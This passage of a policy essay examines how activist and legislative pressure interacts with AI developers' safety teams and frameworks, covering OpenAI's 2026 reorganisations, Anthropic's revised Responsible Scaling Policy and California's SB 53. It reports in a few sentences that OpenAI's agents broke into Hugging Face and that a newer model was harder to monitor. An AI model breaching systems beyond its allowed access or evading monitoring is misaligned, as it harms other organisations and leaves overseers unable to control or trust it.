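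### The 2026 reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI closed its mission alignment team around the same time. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". Achiam had been the kind of internal ally activists hope for. In October 2025, when OpenAI was subpoenaing non-profit groups that had criticised it, he wrote publicly that this "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might risk his career. OpenAI defended the subpoenas, and his support did not win the groups a concession. Achiam kept a senior job, and no public evidence connects the team's closure with his remark.

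OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in less than two weeks after it merged its safety teams into research in July 2026. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper had not withdrawn its report.

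The two sides agree that separate people lead on separate risks, but disagree on whether a preparedness team still exists. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected its story and apologised. It understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. If so, outsiders have lost one person who answered for preparedness as a whole. A group worried about biological weapons may now have a more expert contact, if it can find out who that is.

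The dispute made little difference to legislators, who wrote to Altman rather than to anyone on a safety team. On August 10, a week before the newspaper's report became widely known, 29 members of the House of Representatives sent him 23 questions in a letter published by Representative Casar's office (2026). Two relied on the company's Preparedness Framework. In one, the members asked how OpenAI had classified the models involved in the break-in, on what date and by whom. In the other, they repeated the Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. They could do this whether or not a preparedness team existed, because the framework was still public.

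OpenAI replied on August 31, mostly by pointing to a conference talk, a blog post and reports by outside investigators. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed a question about classification among those still unanswered.

In February OpenAI publicly explained how it had classified a model after a small non-profit complained. By September it had not given 29 members of Congress a comparable explanation. Receptivity seems to have fallen after the reorganisation, but the risk of a lawsuit is a better explanation than the idea that the preparedness team had made OpenAI more open. On August 4 a group of state attorneys general (2026) had told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned of penalties in any litigation if it did not. Its lawyers had good reason to volunteer little, and California sued in November.

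The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. A safety team's written warnings can therefore help outsiders long after the team is dissolved, if someone can compel the company to hand them over.

Other critics turned to the safety structures that remained. In a letter of September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office asked when the Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations. The letter cited a social media post by Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, for OpenAI's admission that its newest model was harder to monitor. Safety staff can evidently give outsiders useful information while still employed. A day later, Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley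 had opened an investigation and sent Altman 16 questions.

### Demands before and after

OpenAI has dissolved enough safety teams, and has had enough critics, to allow a rough comparison. The table covers demands made during the ten months the Superalignment team existed and after OpenAI dissolved it.

| Demand | Superalignment team | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| The White House's voluntary safety commitments, July 2023 | In place | Agreed |
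| The British government's request for published safety policies, autumn 2023 | In place | Published one |
| The Seoul commitments on safety frameworks, May 2024 | Closed days earlier | Agreed |
| An end to agreements that silenced former staff, May 2024 | Closed | Released most former staff |
| The senators' question about the 20% promise, July 2024 | Closed | Renewed the promise in looser terms |
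| Calls for the nonprofit to keep control, 2024–25 | Closed | Agreed |
| The House members' questions about Hugging Face, August 2026 | Closed | Answered some |

OpenAI did not become noticeably less receptive in the year after the closure. It may even have conceded more, as the absorption view predicts. But governments made the two earlier demands, and OpenAI gave up little by agreeing to them. The later demands came when the company was more famous, one of its founders was suing it, and it needed two attorneys general to accept its restructuring. Any of these could explain the concessions. The list also leaves out requests that outsiders made privately to the safety teams, where an internal ally would have helped most.

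The closures suggest that outsiders got more of their leverage from written promises and former staff than from the teams. Legislators cited the 20% pledge and the Preparedness Framework, and former employees supplied the evidence that OpenAI had fallen short. But without the team, OpenAI would probably never have made the 20% pledge, and some of those employees might never have joined.

### Retreats in other industries

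Companies outside AI have also been cutting back, but the evidence on how this affected activists' success is poor. Weinreb Group counted fewer chief sustainability officers in its latest survey, and shareholders filed fewer proposals in 2026. However, the SEC's retreat could explain the drop in proposals just as well as the drop in officers could.

Diversity programmes show more clearly how a company's retreat can create a grievance. Target, the US retail chain, ended its diversity goals in January 2025, and customers began a boycott. In May, Target named the reaction to its decision as one cause of a 3.8% quarterly fall in comparable sales, but it had not restored the goals.

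A company can also close a team as a concession to activists who oppose the team's work. In June 2024 Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and garden shops, said it would eliminate its diversity jobs and goals after a campaign by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Supporters of the diversity programme lost their contacts inside the company because the company had been receptive to the programme's opponents.

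## Whether pressure on responsive companies discourages safety structures

Activists who want companies to build stronger responsibility structures might unintentionally discourage them from doing so. If campaigners mainly press the AI developers that publish safety frameworks and employ safety teams, other developers may conclude that these measures attract pressure and bring no benefit. Activists could then win many campaigns but have fewer companies they can influence.

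The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company that creates a structure faces more campaigns than it otherwise would.
2. Managers expect this when they decide whether to create one.
3. The extra campaigns cost the company more than the structure is worth to it.
4. Companies therefore create fewer structures, or weaker ones.

A structure can attract campaigns and still pay for itself if it reduces the cost of each one. That cost includes lost sales, managers' time and whatever the company concedes. For example, a company with a committee may hear a complaint early and settle it before anyone calls a boycott. The figures in this table are invented.

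| | Campaigns a year | Cost of each | Cost of the structure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No framework | 4 | $5 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Detailed framework | 8 | $2 million | $1 million | $17 million |
| Vague framework | 5 | $3 million | $1 million | $16 million |

Here the detailed framework doubles the number of campaigns but saves the company $3 million a year. It would no longer save money if each campaign cost more than about $2.4 million. But the vague framework costs even less, because it gives critics less to quote. Pressure on responsive companies may therefore lead them to weaken their frameworks, even if it doesn't lead them to go without one.

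### What large US companies did

The premise that structures attract campaigns has only weak support. Companies with a committee or report face somewhat more campaigns, but campaigns also lead companies to create committees and reports.

There is better evidence on whether companies find the structures worthwhile. No company that McDonnell and colleagues followed gave up a report or committee. Companies that had one of the two were also more likely to adopt the other, which managers probably wouldn't have wanted if the first had caused more trouble than it was worth. However, giving up a structure can itself provoke a campaign, as Target found, so companies may keep structures they regret. It is also impossible to tell from the data which companies considered a committee and decided against it. If the prospect of more pressure did deter some companies, the effect was too weak to stop reports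 and committees from spreading.

Resisting activists may not spare a company from pressure either. Activists targeted the most resistant companies in the study most heavily, perhaps because these were also the most prominent.

McDonnell and colleagues conjecture that receptive companies later restricted access because their openness had brought in too many proposals, which would give the deterrence argument some support. If they are right, the companies became less receptive but kept their committees and reports.

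### Companies that hide their good works

Some companies respond to the risk of criticism by keeping quiet. In an article for LSE Business Review, W. Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis describe their study of members of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies with strong records on sustainability. The share of members that publicised their place on the index rose from 15% in 1999 to 78% in 2014, but companies were less likely to mention it after an oil spill, an environmental lawsuit or a similar event. Carlos and Lewis think these companies feared that critics would call them hypocrites.

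The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices belonged to the index for 14 straight years. It announced its membership in its annual sustainability report except in two years when it faced a lawsuit over building a campus in an environmentally sensitive area. Boycotts and protests also made companies less likely to publicise their membership, according to *Green hush campaigns against sustainable businesses cause them to go silent*.

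This supports the premise that managers anticipate criticism and act on it. It doesn't show that criticism makes companies behave worse, since the silent companies stayed on the index. Carlos and Lewis worry that, over time, good practices will spread less because competitors never hear of them.

An AI developer's silence about its safety structures would do more damage, because outsiders can't hold a company to a safety framework they have never read. A board committee can still do its work without publicity.

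A company that now says less about its responsibility work may also be trying to avoid critics who oppose that work. Activists such as Robby Starbuck attack companies for having diversity programmes at all, and hedge funds target companies that spend heavily on responsibility. Researchers who find a company saying less about its climate goals would need to know which critics it was worried about before blaming environmental campaigners.

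### Why activists protest at Anthropic

Anthropic presents itself as taking the dangers of AI seriously, and some activists have targeted it for that reason. In 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside its offices. According to Futurism's *Defiance AI-o*, he said that if the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not stop, Amodei "owes me an explanation, to my face".

In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a LessWrong discussion, one writer explained why Anthropic was a better place for a hunger strike than OpenAI. Many Anthropic employees care about safety, so the writer expected a hunger striker at the entrance to start more arguments inside the company, especially if security guards removed him. Amodei had also spoken publicly about the risks. The writer also gave the practical reason that earlier protesters had got into trouble at OpenAI, where some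 had chained themselves up.

Activists have much the same reasons for targeting responsive companies in other industries.

The objections to singling out such companies come mostly from people who are not protesters. Sharon Gilad, for example, worried in Jotwell that irresponsible companies would escape pressure. Another objection, specific to AI, is that if only the most careful developer slows down, a less careful one may take the lead.

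The group Stop the AI Race has largely avoided this problem by making the same demand of every company. It wants each chief executive to promise to pause developing more powerful models if every other major developer credibly does the same. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reports that dozens of the group's supporters gathered at Anthropic in March 2026 before going on to OpenAI and xAI. A march that July started at OpenAI. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, praised the "elegance" of the demand and would not have joined a march against AI in general.

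A company that agrees to the demand gives up nothing until its rivals agree too, so the campaign doesn't penalise the most responsive developer. The promise might therefore never lead to a pause, because the rivals may not agree. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, insists on a commitment and won't accept a chief executive's statement of what the company expects to do (Trazzi, in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*).

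Other supporters have tried to make it easier for the companies' own staff to join the protests. *You should come to The AI Protest* told employees that their company had "gestured at this in principle" without committing, and that they would be marching for a shared goal rather than against their employer.

### Anthropic's 2026 policy revision

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew the most demanding promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had promised to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it lacked the required safeguards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote had already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones.

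Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting its models from theft by state-backed hackers, for example, has become a recommendation. The company kept its existing safeguards and added a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic (2026) calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a risk report every three to six months.

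Competition is the best-supported explanation for the change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards it had promised for future models, and that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high.

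Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* linked the revision to threats from the US Defense Department. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had been pushing for it since February 2025, so threats made around the time of its release can't have prompted it, though they could have affected the timing. Anthropic complained that the government was doing too little about safety. It had hoped governments would require safeguards of everyone by the time its own promises became very burdensome.

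Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky gives protests as a reason, but critics did affect how Karnofsky thinks about commitments. Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that he always expected to revise the first policy, which he helped devise, and was frustrated that many people treated any loosening as dishonourable. He says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy had he foreseen this. He now prefers the company to make fewer commitments when it doesn't understand well what they might require.

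This is direct evidence for the deterrence argument, because it comes from someone who designs such policies and describes wanting a weaker one in response to criticism. But it is one person's account, and Karnofsky has an interest in persuading critics to be gentler. He says Anthropic revised the policy mainly because the old one had design flaws. If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to pause, so staff felt great pressure to conclude that no model had. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he disliked the incentive.

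The critics Karnofsky describes objected to Anthropic weakening its promises, not to it making them. Their objections may have protected the old policy for a while, since he needed a year of effort to replace it. Anthropic has revised the new policy more often than the old one. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July 2026, compared with three revisions in the 29 months before February. Some of these may have been minor.

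Outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to a promise that would have made it very embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund doubt that a risk report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause the same outcry. They also fear that other developers will use Anthropic's revision of its framework as an excuse to weaken their own. On balance, they came to view the revision more favourably, partly because the risk reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

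Karnofsky gives some reason to think published reports can restrain a company. Anthropic published an account of its safeguards in May 2025, and when staff later considered loosening them, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, decides what to leave out, and has to submit them to outside review only in limited circumstances.

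### How a law can reward vague plans

California's SB 53 gives developers another reason to promise less, because the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. Suppose one company promises to publish the results of its tests for biological weapons risks within 30 days of releasing a model, and publishes them a week late. Another promises to share results "where appropriate" and never does. The first company has broken its framework, even though it told the public more than the second, which can argue that it complied.

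Precise promises attracted criticism even before the law took effect. In 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* judged the company by the wording of its 2023 policy. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, OpenAI could defend itself by pointing out that its wording was ambiguous.

Developers can also put their legal promises and their more ambitious goals in different documents. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to help meet its legal duties. This separation may make the goals in its Responsible Scaling Policy harder to enforce, even though campaigners are more likely to quote them.

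Supporters of legal minimums can reply that, without a law, a developer that wanted to avoid criticism could publish no framework at all. Activist pressure can still lead a large developer to make its framework vaguer, but SB 53 requires it to have one.

That reply depends on how much the legal minimum requires. Legislators could raise it by requiring particular tests or safeguards, but Karnofsky has found that they are much more willing to require what developers already do. If fear of criticism leads developers to promise and do less now, legislators may also require less later.

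On August 21, 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to raise the minimum requirements in SB 53, an AI law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

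OpenAI's request for more regulation from California suggests that pressure on one company can help spread safeguards to others. OpenAI was already paying for tighter security, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it had reason to want its competitors to pay for it too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the new rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The existing law applies its strictest duties only to large companies, which would limit this protection unless legislators extended the new rules to smaller ones.

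OpenAI made its request in a LinkedIn post that committed the company to nothing, at a time when it badly needed to look responsible. But if the state adopted such a rule, developers could no longer avoid the duty by leaving it out of their frameworks.

### What campaigners could do

Campaigners could make detailed frameworks more attractive by publicly crediting developers that keep specific promises. In the invented example, the detailed framework costs the company $1 million a year more than the vague one, so the company would choose the detailed one if the recognition were worth more than that.

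The evidence on praise is mixed. *Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue* (Lewis and Carlos, 2022) examines why companies sometimes lower their performance after receiving a good rating, and connects this to the pressure to put shareholders first. A company whose investors dislike spending on safety might react the same way. But companies that worked with a confrontational environmental group faced less hostility from other groups, so approval from a tough critic may benefit a developer. Neither finding shows that praise leads companies to create stronger structures.

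Campaigners could also put more pressure on developers that promise little. This would reduce the advantage of having no framework or a vague one. Such pressure may already have worked on xAI, which published its overdue framework after the Midas Project complained. But groups that switch to these targets would probably lose more often at first. The activist investor that Barko, Cremers and Renneboog studied had more success with companies that already had good records.

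An easier step would be for critics to judge each revision on its merits, as Karnofsky wants, instead of assuming that any loosening is a betrayal. Campaigners could partly do this by saying in advance which changes they would accept, such as replacing a test that no longer works, and which they would oppose, such as dropping a safeguard because a competitor lacks it. Developers would then risk less by making a specific promise, but would still face pressure if they abandoned it. No study has tested whether this would lead them to promise more.
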